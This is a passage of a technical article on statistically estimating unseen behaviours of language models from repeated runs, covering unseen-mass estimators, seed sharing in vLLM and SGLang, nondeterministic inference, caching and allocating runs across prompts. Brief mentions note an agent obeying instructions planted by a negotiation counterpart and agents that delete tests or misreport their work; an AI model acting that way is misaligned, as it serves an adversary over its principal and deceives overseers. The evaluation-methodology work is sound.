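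The soft count can't exceed the number of runs, so the hybrid estimates at most 10 behaviours when all ten runs differ. But ten different results in ten runs suggest at least 19 behaviours, by the birthday argument used earlier for Louvain.

McCabe and colleagues tested the estimator on five open-weight models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. They used the estimated number of behaviours to correct *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely the model's answers are spread over different meanings, equal to −Σ p log p. They compared entropy estimates from 10 samples with a reference value from 100, and didn't measure errors in the number of behaviours. The table gives the range of mean squared errors across the five models.

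| Questions | No correction | Good–Turing correction | Hybrid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO (several acceptable answers) | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and question set, but its errors were still large. A mean squared error of 0.8 means a typical error of about 0.9. If the logarithms are natural, that is like misjudging the number of equally likely answers by a factor of about 2.4.

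The uncorrected figures are mostly too low because ten samples miss many possible answers. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose answers have probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Even with only five possible answers, ten runs miss one of them on average. The correction can also make the estimate too high. For three POTATO questions, Gemma-3-12B gave a very rare second answer within its first ten runs, and the hybrid entropy was still about ten times the reference value after 100 runs.

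The reference is only another sample. McCabe and colleagues justify using 100 runs by showing that each extra batch of ten added little new information well before the hundredth run. This is a reasonable argument for entropy, which rare answers barely affect, but a weaker one for a list of behaviours, because 100 runs can easily miss a behaviour that has a 1% chance of appearing in each run.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, tested the number of behaviours directly. Their estimator, SHADE, also combines a count-based estimate with a network-based one, but makes three changes:

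- It estimates the unseen share from behaviours seen twice as well as singletons, using weights that depend on n. When ten runs all differ, this part of the estimator gives 24 behaviours instead of dividing by zero.
- If the estimated coverage is high, it averages the two estimates, giving the count-based one more weight as coverage rises. If coverage is low, it uses a smooth version of the maximum.
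- It then adds a small correction, (K − 1)/2n.

Pan and colleagues generated 100 answers to each question, took smaller samples from them, and measured how far each estimate was from the number of meanings in the full 100. The table gives the average error for several sample sizes.

| Method | 5 runs | 10 runs | 25 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of meanings seen, K | 4.18 | 3.65 | 2.66 | 1.54 |
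| Good–Turing, Kn/(n − f₁) | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| McCabe and colleagues' hybrid | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| SHADE | 2.86 | 3.01 | 2.05 | 1.14 |

SHADE was the most accurate at every sample size, but at 10 runs its advantage over the older hybrid was negligible. Extra runs helped more than a better formula, since counting the meanings in 50 runs gave a smaller error than using SHADE on 25. However, the errors at 50 runs make every method look more accurate than it is, because the sample already contained half of the reference answers.

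If the grouping is consistent, the plain count can only be too low in this test, so lists from ten runs left out between three and four of the meanings that appeared in 100 runs. None of the estimators comes with a guarantee. Mao and Lindsay showed that the data often can't support any upper limit on the number of classes, so an estimate of 11 behaviours doesn't justify stopping once 11 have been found.

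### The most common behaviour still unseen

The maximum unseen probability, which is the probability of the most common behaviour not yet seen, is much easier to bound than the number of unseen behaviours.

The chance of seeing something new can stay high even when everything unseen is rare. In the breast cancer samples studied by Colombi and colleagues, new mutations kept turning up at an almost constant rate as they added patients, so the list was nowhere near complete. Yet their method put the prevalence of every unseen mutation below roughly 1% of patients, so the sample was already large enough for someone looking for common mutations.

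The simplest limit applies when the evaluator has a codebook with a known number of categories, M. A behaviour with probability ε or more has at most an e^(−nε) chance of not appearing in n runs. The chance that any of the M categories is both this common and missing is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to the permitted error α gives

ε = ln(M/α)/n

For a codebook with six categories, 100 runs and 95% confidence, the limit is 4.8%. The number of categories, M, has little effect because it is inside a logarithm. Doubling it to 12 raises the limit only to 5.5%, so an evaluator who isn't sure of M can safely guess high.

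Colombi and colleagues warn against replacing M with the number of categories still missing, even though counting those that have already appeared seems wasteful. Suppose a codebook has 21 categories, of which 20 have a probability of 3% each and the last has 40%. In about 40% of samples of 100 runs, exactly one category is missing. The shortcut would then limit that category's probability to ln(1/0.05)/100, which is just under 3% and therefore too low. The evaluator would be wrong about 40% of the time instead of 5%, because they used the data to choose which category to test and then calculated the limit as if they had named it beforehand.

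### When the number of categories has no limit

The impossibility result that Colombi and colleagues proved for an unlimited number of categories applies when one run can show several of them. This can happen with AI agents, which may delete a test, search the web and misreport their work in a single run.

To see why no limit set in advance can hold, suppose someone claims that after 100 runs, every missing behaviour has a probability below 10%. A behaviour with a probability of exactly 10% has only a 0.003% chance of being missing. But if a model has 2,000 independent behaviours this common, the chance that at least one is missing is above 5%. The same argument defeats any other limit below 100%, given enough behaviours. (The proof that Colombi and colleagues print uses a single uncertain category and confuses the chance of seeing it with the chance of missing it, but the theorem is correct.)

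The counterexample requires each run to show about 200 behaviours on average, and an evaluator would notice that. Colombi and colleagues therefore base their limit on the average number of behaviours per run, S, which they estimate from the data with a safety margin. A simplified form extends the argument that gave 117 runs earlier. At most S/ε behaviours can have a probability of ε or more, so the limit is the value of ε at which

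(S/ε)(1 − ε)ⁿ = α

If every run shows exactly one behaviour, S is 1 and doesn't need to be estimated. The impossibility result doesn't apply, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives limits that don't depend on the number of categories. The simplified formula gives a limit of 5.7% for 100 runs, even if the model has infinitely many behaviours. This is lower than ln(M/α)/n for any codebook with 15 or more categories. With three behaviours per run and S known, the limit rises only to 6.6%.

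Samples A and B have the same limit, 5.7%, because it depends only on the number of runs. Based on the Good–Turing estimate, about 9% of the probability in sample B is probably still unseen, but the limit means that no single missing behaviour is likely to have a probability above 5.7%.

### Stopping on the maximum, and a test with spurious categories

Colombi and colleagues' rule is to stop sampling once the limit falls to a chosen tolerance. They say that the guarantee holds at the stopping point "by construction", and they make no correction for checking the limit repeatedly. No correction is needed when the limit depends only on the number of runs, because the evaluator can calculate the stopping point before starting. For one behaviour per run and 95% confidence, the stopping point is the same 117 runs for a tolerance of 5%, and 757 for a tolerance of 1%.

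When the limit also depends on an estimate of S, the rule involves optional stopping, which the proof for a fixed sample size doesn't cover. The problem is probably small, because S affects the limit only slightly and its estimate soon stabilises. In Colombi and colleagues' simulations, the error rate stayed far below 5%.

Those simulations tested whether the rule still worked with spurious rare categories. Each simulated community had 1,500 species, and the aim was to find every species present in at least 0.5% of samples. Colombi and colleagues tried four patterns of prevalence, with 200 datasets for each setting. To imitate sequencing errors, they replaced up to 0.5% of the sightings with new species that appeared only once. They compared two versions of their rule, one for when the number of categories is known and one for when it isn't, with a rule from ecology that stops sampling when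 estimated coverage exceeds 99%.

Both versions of their rule missed a target species in at most 0.5% of datasets, with or without spurious species. The coverage rule missed at least one target species in 97% to 100% of datasets for three of the four patterns. For the fourth, which had a long tail of rare species, it missed none but took far more samples than necessary. Raising the target coverage doesn't solve the problem, because if 1% of sightings are spurious, the errors keep adding singletons and a rule that requires 99% coverage never stops.

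The version without a known number of categories had an advantage in this test because it uses only the average number of species per sample, and each simulated error left that average unchanged by replacing one sighting with another. Similarly, when a language model shows one behaviour per run, false splits can't delay the stop, although they still add spurious entries to the list.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the coverage rule, which has a different aim. In one pattern, all 1,500 species were equally common, each appearing in 5% of samples. At 99% coverage, about 15 species are still missing. The rule has met its target, since missing species account for only 1% of sightings, but the result counts as a failure because all 15 are above the 0.5% threshold.

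## What the rules require of seeds and servers

The guarantees in the last three sections hold only if the runs are independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about. The runs must not influence each other or share random numbers, and they must happen under the conditions that the claim covers. A thousand runs on a lightly loaded server one afternoon can support a claim about that server that afternoon, but a claim about how customers will use the model next month also covers busy servers, other times of day and perhaps other versions of the model.

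Many evaluators give every run a different seed to make the runs independent, but this isn't always necessary, and it isn't sufficient. If an evaluator draws 1,000 seeds at random from 0 to 32,767, about 985 of them will be different on average, and losing 15 runs in 1,000 hardly matters. Runs can also be independent without any seeds. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, draws separate random numbers for each request that has no seed. Runs with different seeds can still share a server state, a conversation or an arbitrary ordering of the input.

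### Repeated seeds

Suppose a system is deterministic, so the same prompt, settings and seed always give the same output. An evaluator freezes a list of behaviours and then does 100 more runs, cycling through seeds 1 to 5. If nothing new appears, the rule of three seems to put the unseen share below 3%. But runs 6 to 100 are copies of the first five, so the evaluator has made only five draws, and the correct 95% limit is

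1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

In the earlier four-behaviour example, full compliance has a probability of 1%, so five draws miss it 95% of the time. Repeating the same five seeds any number of times wouldn't change that.

The stopping rules can't detect this problem because they use only the counts. Every output appears 20 times, so there are no singletons and the Good–Turing estimate is 0%. No run after the fifth produces a new output, so any rule that stops sampling after a long enough gap will eventually do so. The clearest symptom is identical long replies recurring at regular intervals. Matches between short replies such as "Yes" are weak evidence, since they often happen by chance.

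An evaluator can avoid this by numbering the runs and using each run's number as its seed, or by sending no seed at all. Before choosing the second option, the evaluator needs to check how the server handles requests without a seed. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, relied on vLLM 0.6.3 to generate a new random seed whenever they didn't set one. In version 0.10.2, which Liu and Han used, a program-wide seed determines the draws for requests without their own seed, so those draws can repeat after a restart. An evaluator who restarts the server before each batch of 100 runs could collect the same 100 replies each time.

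### One seed for a whole batch

Even if an evaluator uses each seed only once, a single seed may apply to hundreds of requests. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number q for each token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then picks the token with the largest p/q, where p is the token's probability. A very small q makes a token much more likely to be picked at that step, but over many draws each token is picked with exactly its own probability.

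A request with a seed gets its own random number generator, which starts from that seed. Users commonly send a batch of prompts with one set of sampling settings. If those settings include a seed, every request's generator starts in the same state, so all the requests use the same values of q at any given token position.

Liu and Han calculate how much this matters. If a token's draw is x, it wins in any one request with probability

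exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

Averaged over all possible values of the random draw x, a token's chance of being chosen equals its probability p, but x is the same for every request in the batch. If a token with a probability of 5% receives a draw of 0.051, low enough that only one draw in 20 is smaller, it is chosen 38% of the time. In one batch of 800 replies to different prompts, the token for "in" appeared at the same position in 262 replies, when about 5 would have been expected.

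When requests share a seed, each reply is still an exact sample from the model, but the replies aren't independent. Testing a single request can't reveal the problem. Suppose that for each of 200 prompts, the model complies 10% of the time, with a reply that starts with "Sure", and otherwise starts its reply with "I". With separate seeds, the chance that no reply starts with "Sure" is less than one in a billion. With one shared seed, either all 200 replies start with "Sure" or none do, so the evaluator has a 90% chance of seeing no compliance.

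The effect is even stronger when the prompts are identical. Liu and Han sent a small model 64 requests in one call, each asking for 64 samples, for a total of 4,096. The last column gives the share of replies whose first three words matched those of another reply.

| Prompts | Seed | vLLM version | Different texts among 4,096 | Shared openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | One for all | 0.5.4 | 64 | 100% |
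| Identical | One for all | 0.10.2 | 166 | 99% |
| Different | One for all | 0.5.4 | 4,080 | 25% |
| Different | None | 0.5.4 | 4,085 | 9% |

vLLM varies the seed between the samples of one request but not between requests, so each of the 64 identical requests returned the same 64 replies. If the replies were independent, 4,096 of them with nothing new would put the unseen share below 0.07%. With only 64 draws, the limit is 4.6%.

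The 166 texts from the newer version still came from only 64 sets of random draws. Small rounding differences made some copies diverge late in the reply, so counting distinct texts would overstate the number of independent runs. When the prompts differ, duplicates almost disappear, and the main symptom is that too many replies open with the same words.

Other programs assign seeds differently. According to Liu and Han, the standard generation function in Hugging Face's library keeps the replies in a batch independent. SGLang, another program for running models, has a deterministic mode that gives every sample in a request the same seed. Asking for 64 samples in one request would therefore produce 64 copies of the same reply in that mode, though it is safe in vLLM. A proposed fix for SGLang was open in September 2026.

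Liu and Han also found signs of this problem in published data from a study of models trained on their own output. One dataset had 12,531 rows but only 907 different texts, and 167 of these texts, each repeated 54 to 60 times, made up three quarters of the rows. This repetition fits the study's script, which sent 64 identical prompts per call with one seed, but some of it could have come from the model itself.

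Sharing seeds can affect evaluations in less obvious ways. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested how well AI agents represent people in negotiations, using the same schedule of seeds in every negotiation. Rerunning two models with two other seeds barely changed the overall success rate. But Qwen3.5-9B obeyed an instruction planted by the other side in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases for the three seeds. With about 200 independent negotiations, the standard error of such a rate is at most about 3.5 percentage points. The shared random draws may have pushed many negotiations in the same direction, although this was the widest spread among several rates and could still be chance.

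To avoid duplicate replies from a shared seed, an evaluator can give every request its own seed. Before a long series of runs, the evaluator can also send one prompt 20 times in a single batch at temperature 1 and check whether any long replies match.

### When the same seed gives different texts

On most servers, repeating a request with the same seed can still produce a different reply. Thinking Machines traces this to the way computers add numbers. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

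A common explanation is that a GPU's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause, because a server that processes exactly the same batch of requests gives exactly the same results. What varies is how many requests from other users are in the batch:

1. The server's load determines the size of the batch.
2. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split long sums differently for different batch sizes.
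3. The different order of addition changes the token scores slightly.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order. The replies then differ from that token on.

*Batch-invariant* kernels add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three kinds of operation that involve long sums. In its experiment with the prompt about Richard Feynman, the new kernels reduced the 80 different texts to one. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

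SGLang's developers built on this work to add a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports their tests, in which 50 trials of the same prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode but always one in deterministic mode. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average. Even at temperatures above 0, it always gives the same reply to the same input and seed. When it was released, it didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

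These differences can mislead a stopping rule by making repeated seeds look like fresh runs. When Liu and Han reran prompts with the same seed, only 13% of replies from one model and 7% from another were byte-identical. But they could still predict about 98% of the tokens in the original replies by reconstructing the random draws from the seed and correcting the prediction after each mismatch. Most of the randomness was therefore shared. All 1,000 replies about Feynman had the same first 102 tokens, and whether a reply will be a refusal is often settled long before that point.

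Zhu and colleagues tested how much repeating runs with a fixed seed adds. They ran four models on three sets of questions with 16 different seeds, which gave 48 tests per model, and repeated every question up to 16 times with each seed. The table shows how many repetitions it took for the average score to stop changing.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
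| 7 billion | 26 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 44 |
| 32 billion | 0 | 2 | 31 | 3 | 12 |

In a third of all tests, the score never changed after the first repetition. The scores may have converged quickly, or the later repetitions may have been copies of the first. The tests in the last column may not have settled, because 16 repetitions was the maximum. Scores varied more for larger models, but the scores alone can't show how much of that variation was independent.

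Changing the seed moved the scores much more than repeating an ordinary evaluation did, where two averages of 64 runs with fresh seeds differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Large differences between seeds are to be expected even if no seed is special. On one set of 30 maths problems, single runs of the smallest model with fresh seeds had a standard deviation of about 6 points. Averaging 16 independent runs would reduce this to 1.5 points, while averaging 16 copies of one run would leave it at 6. This is a simpler explanation than Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the models are extremely sensitive to the seed.

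Rounding differences are usually too small to matter when every run has a fresh seed and a temperature near 1, because the random draws vary far more. They matter most at temperature 0, where the rounding differences caused by changes in server load may be the only source of variety. Runs are then independent only if the load varies independently between them, which is unlikely if the evaluator sends them all at once. Batch-invariant kernels remove this variety, but if customers' requests run on ordinary kernels, the evaluator is testing a slightly different system from the one customers use.

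Guidance from providers such as Cohere and OpenAI covers how closely the same seed will reproduce a reply. Liu and Han note that vLLM's guide to reproducibility doesn't cover what happens when several requests share a seed. None of this guidance guarantees that requests with different seeds will be independent, so evaluators have to check for independence themselves.

### Runs bunched in time

Fresh seeds don't help if a behaviour appears only under certain server conditions. A provider might send a small share of traffic to a new version of a model, or switch to a smaller model when demand is high. Suppose such a condition holds 5% of the time, and half the replies under it show a behaviour that never appears otherwise. The behaviour's overall rate is 2.5%, so a set of 1,000 independent runs would miss it about once in 100 billion times. But if all 1,000 runs happen in one afternoon and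 the condition doesn't change during it, the chance of missing the behaviour is 95%.

Spreading the runs out over time is far more effective than adding more. If each run happens at a separate random time, and the server's states at those times are independent, 119 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. Running at regular times is riskier, because runs at nine every morning may always encounter the same server load.

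Some states last too long for random run times to sample them reliably. A model version that is in use for 5% of the year may be available for 18 consecutive days, and runs at random times within a single week could easily miss them. No sample can cover a version that doesn't exist yet. The claim should therefore name the model version and the period it covers, and the evaluator should restart the count when the version changes.

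If the server's state changes between runs, several new behaviours may appear close together after a long gap. To investigate, the evaluator needs to have recorded the time of each run and any version information the server returned. OpenAI's 2023 guide describes a "system fingerprint" for this purpose, which changes when the provider changes the system's configuration. The absence of such clusters doesn't rule out a changing state, because 1,000 runs that all fall within a single state would show none.

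### Several answers in one context, and cached answers

Asking for ten answers in one request saves money, but the model then generates later answers with the earlier ones in its context. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) measured the effect on simulated survey answers. Two models answered for 2,000 people described by short profiles, with either one person or ten people per request. Everything else stayed the same, and each request had its own seed.

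Putting ten people in one request exaggerated the correlations between their answers, for example between trust in one institution and trust in another. The average strength of these correlations rose from 0.36 to 0.46 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.36 to 0.60 for Llama-3.3-70B. It was 0.19 among the real people in the survey.

In a second experiment, Robinson tested whether the earlier answers changed the later ones. The models received answers for nine people and had to produce a tenth person's. In one version, people with a higher body mass index spent more time sitting, and in the other they spent less. Both versions used the same profiles and individual values, and only the pairing of the values differed. Over many repetitions, the correlation between Qwen's two values for the tenth person was 0.96 in the first version and −0.67 in the second. Even one earlier answer can have an effect.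 When there was only one previous person and Robinson hid that person's answers from the model, the average error in the correlations fell from 0.32 to 0.21.

These experiments show that answers in a shared context can't be treated as independent runs, though they didn't count distinct behaviours. A count based on such answers could be too low or too high. A model may repeat its first answer ten times, which hides rarer behaviours, or it may avoid repeating itself and list behaviours it would hardly ever show in separate requests.

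Robinson proposes that dividing the same profiles among requests in a different way shouldn't materially change the results, a property called *request-partition invariance*. An evaluator can test it by collecting the same number of answers one at a time and ten at a time, then comparing how often each behaviour appears. The safest policy is to start a new conversation for every run and count each request once. For agents, this also means deleting any files or notes left by earlier runs. Robinson found that shared requests matched the human distribution of individual answers better, but an evaluator still needs runs from separate requests to support a claim about separate requests.

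Some applications cache a reply and return it whenever the same prompt arrives again. If the cache keeps each reply for an hour, 1,000 requests over five hours may contain only five draws, and the limit on the unseen share is again 45%. The usual signs are identical long replies and unusually short response times. The evaluator should turn the cache off if possible. Adding a random string to each prompt would also avoid cached replies, but it changes the prompt and could change the behaviour.

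Servers often use another kind of cache, which stores calculations for the prompt instead of the reply. This cache doesn't copy answers, because the model still draws new tokens each time. But it can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which is another reason the same seed may give different texts.

### A fixed input order

Inputs often contain items whose order shouldn't matter, such as the options in a multiple-choice question or the documents in a search result. If every run uses the same order, the evaluator sees only the behaviours that can occur with that order.

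Morea and De Stefano showed this with community detection, where the software has to read the nodes of a network in some order. They built a network from four *cliques*, which are groups of nodes that all link to each other, with five nodes in each. The cliques formed a ring, and a node in the centre linked to all four. An algorithm can put the central node in any of the cliques or leave it on its own, so there are five natural results. Morea and De Stefano ran six algorithms 1,000 times with the nodes in a fixed order and 1,000 times with a new random order for every run.

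| Algorithm | Where the central node went with a fixed order |
|---|---|
| Edge Betweenness | Always the same clique |
| Walktrap | Always the same clique |
| Louvain | Usually the same clique |
| Infomap | Always on its own |
| Leiden | Always on its own |
| Label Propagation | Varied, with no noticeable effect of order |

The first five algorithms gave less one-sided results when the order changed with every run. Morea and De Stefano argue that an unbiased algorithm should produce all five results equally often. The network's symmetry requires equal frequency only among the four results that place the central node in a clique, because leaving that node on its own is a different kind of result.

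A stopping rule can fail badly when every run uses the same order. Walktrap gave the same result in all 1,000 runs with a fixed order, so the rule of three puts the unseen share below 0.3%. That bound is correct for that order. But Walktrap never leaves a node on its own, and with random orders it must place that node in each of the four cliques equally often. Across all orders, the unseen share is therefore 75%.

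Order affects language models too. Zhu and colleagues rearranged the options in difficult science questions and moved the correct answer to different positions. Most of these changes shifted scores by more than 5 percentage points. Putting the instructions before the question instead of after shifted scores by less than 2 points.

The evaluator should shuffle the document order independently for each run only if the claim covers all orders. If the deployed system always lists its documents by date, the evaluator should do the same, because shuffling would test a different distribution of inputs.

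### Independence and exchangeability

Runs are *exchangeable* if the same set of results is equally likely in any order. Independent runs from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable runs can be dependent. Morea and De Stefano say that their random orders and the randomness of the algorithms ensure both independence and exchangeability. That is true if every run gets a new random order and fresh random numbers, and nothing else changes.

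A small change to the procedure breaks independence but leaves the runs exchangeable. Suppose an evaluator shuffles the nodes once and then runs Walktrap 1,000 times with that order. The runs are exchangeable because swapping any two changes nothing. But they all give the same result, so the first run determines the other 999. Similarly, runs on one afternoon can be exchangeable but not independent because they share a server state the evaluator doesn't know about.

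Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable series behaves as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then drew every run independently from it. The rule of three still gives a valid limit for the distribution that was picked, such as Walktrap with one node order or a model on one afternoon, but no limit for the others that could have been picked.

Shuffling the input also can't correct for a change over time. If the provider updates the model after run 500, the runs before and after the update come from different distributions, so the series is neither identically distributed nor exchangeable, and shuffling the log afterwards would only hide the change.

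Some dependence between runs is harmless. If a system has 1,000 possible seeds and 100 of them lead to something new, 29 independent draws miss all 100 about 4.7% of the time. If the evaluator never reuses a seed, the runs aren't independent, because each draw changes which seeds are left. But the chance of missing all 100 falls slightly, to 4.5%, so the rule of three is still safe.

### What clustered runs are worth

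Evaluators can't always collect runs one at a time, so they may do them in sessions. Statisticians describe how much such a sample is worth with the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate. For n runs in sessions of m runs each, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same session. If ρ is 0, all the runs count. If it is 1, each session counts as a single run.

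Suppose an evaluator does 1,000 runs in ten sessions of 100, and the correlation for refusals within a session is 0.1. The effective sample size is 1,000/10.9, or about 92. If the refusal rate is 70%, the typical error of the estimate is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the runs were independent. Even a weak correlation can therefore make most of the runs redundant when sessions are long.

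It's tempting to use 92 in the rule of three, but the correlation for refusals may be very different from the correlation for a behaviour that hasn't appeared. Consider two such behaviours:

| Behaviour | Chance of missing it in 92 independent runs | True chance of missing it in the ten sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in 1% of runs, whatever the server state | 40% | 0.004% |
| Appears in half the runs, but only in a state in force for 5% of sessions | 10% | 60% |

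An effective sample size of 92 is far too low for the first behaviour, since all 1,000 runs count, and far too high for the second. The second behaviour's correlation within sessions is about 0.49, so its effective sample size is only 20, and 20 independent runs would indeed miss it about 60% of the time. But the evaluator can't estimate this correlation before the behaviour has appeared.

Resampling has the same limitation. Liu calculates confidence intervals for the negotiation results by resampling whole situations, because the seven versions of each situation are related. This is a good way to allow for clusters when estimating a rate, but it can't reveal a behaviour that is missing from the record, because every new sample comes from that record.

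It is safer to count sessions. The evaluator freezes the list of behaviours, holds sessions at independent random times, and checks whether each one shows anything new. If ten sessions show nothing new, the share of sessions that would show something new is below 26% with 95% confidence. The same limit applies to the share of single runs that would show something new, because a session is at least as likely to show something new as a single run from it. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 sessions with nothing new, whether each has one run or 100. Longer sessions make a rare behaviour more likely to appear while the server is in the right state, but they don't lower the limit.

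## Evaluations whose prompts differ in variability

The rules so far apply to a single prompt, but evaluations often use hundreds. A model may refuse one prompt every time and answer another differently on almost every run. An evaluator must therefore decide how to divide the runs among prompts and whether to rerun old prompts or add new ones. The right choice depends on what the final claim covers.

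### A fixed list or a wider population

A claim about a model's behaviours may cover only a fixed list of prompts, or the wider population of prompts that the list came from. The US standards agency NIST draws the same distinction for test scores in its *New Report* (2026). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all similar questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where only those questions matter. In that case, the randomness of the answers is the only source of error. In most evaluations, the choice of questions is another source of error, which reruns can't reduce.

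Suppose a model shows a certain behaviour half the time on 10% of prompts and never on the others. An evaluator who picks one prompt at random and runs it 59 times will miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, because it never appears on 90% of prompts. An evaluator who runs 59 random prompts once each will miss it with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. The next table compares different ways to divide a budget of 60 runs.

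| Random prompts | Runs of each | Chance of missing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 90% |
| 6 | 10 | 53% |
| 12 | 5 | 29% |
| 30 | 2 | 10% |
| 60 | 1 | 5% |

If the claim covers a fixed list of prompts, adding new ones doesn't help. If ten prompts in a list of 100 each show the behaviour half the time, one run of every prompt will almost certainly show it at least once, but has only a 0.1% chance of showing it on all ten. The evaluator doesn't know which ten they are, so raising that chance to 95% takes eight runs of all 100 prompts.

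New prompts may also cost more than reruns. If writing a prompt costs as much as five runs, running each new prompt three times is the cheapest way to find this behaviour in the wider population.

The new prompts can support a claim about a population only if they come from that population. Jones and colleagues point out that their forecasts of rare behaviours account for growth in the number of queries but not for changes in the kind of query. They add that attackers may adjust their queries to the model, so a random sample of past queries may not represent future attacks.

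### Why the average rate is misleading

A pooled Bernoulli model assumes that every run has the same probability of showing the behaviour, whichever prompt it uses. In the example, that probability is 5%, so the model predicts a 5% chance of missing the behaviour in 59 runs. This prediction is correct if every run uses a new random prompt, but far too low if all the runs use the same prompt.

The error comes from the shape of (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n runs miss a behaviour with probability p. For n of 2 or more, its graph curves upwards, a property called *convexity*. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

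average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ≥ (1 − average of pᵢ)ⁿ

where pᵢ is the behaviour's probability on prompt i. Suppose one prompt never shows the behaviour and another shows it 10% of the time. The chance of missing it in 59 runs is 100% on the first and 0.2% on the second, for an average of about 50%. The pooled model uses the average rate of 5% and again predicts 5%.

Pooling overestimates the chance of seeing a behaviour on a typical prompt. But if every prompt on a fixed list gets the same number of runs, pooling underestimates the chance that the behaviour will appear somewhere on the list, because variation between prompts makes it easier to find. In the list of 100 prompts, running each prompt once misses the behaviour entirely 0.1% of the time, while the pooled model predicts 0.6%.

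*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of convexity in real data. The study used repeated attempts by Pythia models, a family of open-weight language models, at 128 maths problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, so doubling the attempts squares it. The average of this chance over all the problems falls much more slowly, roughly as k⁻ᵇ for k attempts and some constant b, so doubling the attempts only divides the average by about 2ᵇ.

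They prove that this happens when enough problems have success rates close to zero. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that 59 attempts all fail is 1/60, or 1.7%. The pooled model uses the average success rate of 50% and predicts about 2 in a billion billion. Almost all the remaining failures come from the hardest problems.

### What a pooled figure hides

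Suppose an evaluation runs each of 100 prompts 10 times. Ninety of the prompts each always produce a single behaviour, and the other ten each have 20 equally likely behaviours. A behaviour counts as new if it hasn't appeared before on that prompt. After the 1,000 runs, the chance that one more run shows a new behaviour is zero on a constant prompt and averages 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, on a variable one. For a prompt chosen at random, the chance is therefore about 6%.

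An evaluator who accepts a pooled unseen share of 5% could stop at 14 runs per prompt, when the unseen share on the variable prompts would still be about 49%. Pooling the Good–Turing estimate, the share of runs whose behaviour appeared only once, also hides this difference. After 10 runs of each prompt, the estimate averages 6.3% overall but 63% on the variable prompts. Reporting it separately for each prompt would show the difference.

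The models NIST tested scored about 83% on both word problems about tables of data and judging whether logical arguments are valid. Their results on the same question were more consistent for the table problems than for the logic problems, but varied more from one question to another. In the extreme case, a model could score 83% by always answering 83% of the questions correctly and always getting the rest wrong, and reruns would show nothing new. If it instead had an 83% chance of getting each question right, it would take 17 runs of a question to have a 95% chance of seeing a wrong answer.

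### The price of a guarantee for every prompt

Testing one prompt's frozen list at a 5% tolerance and 95% confidence takes 59 fresh runs. With 100 prompts, each test has its own chance of error. If every list had an unseen share of exactly 5%, about five would pass on average, and there would be a 99% chance that at least one passed.

To be 95% confident about all 100 lists at once, the evaluator can divide the permitted error equally among them. Each test then has a permitted error of 0.05/100, or 0.05%, and the number of fresh runs per prompt is

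n = ln(0.0005) / ln(0.95) ≈ 148.2, rounded up to 149

This method, called the Bonferroni correction, works even if the results for different prompts are related. If they are independent, an exact calculation saves only one run per prompt.

| Prompts | Runs of each prompt | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 10 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 100 | 149 | 14,900 |
| 1,000 | 194 | 194,000 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 2,380,000 |

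The correction adds only about 45 runs per prompt for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Most of the runs are needed because every prompt has to be tested separately.

A claim about the average prompt needs far fewer runs. If one fresh run of each of the 100 prompts shows nothing new, the rule of three puts the average unseen share below 3% with 95% confidence. This limit is valid even when prompts differ, because for any given average, this result is most likely when all the prompts have the same unseen share. But the result is weak evidence about any one prompt. If ten of the prompts each had an unseen share of 25% and the other 90 had none, the 100 runs would still show nothing new about 6% of the time.

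### Dividing a budget among prompts

Running every prompt the same number of times can waste runs. In the evaluation with 90 constant prompts, the best use of 1,000 runs is to run each constant prompt once and each variable prompt 91 times. This reduces the unseen share on the variable prompts from 60% to under 1%.

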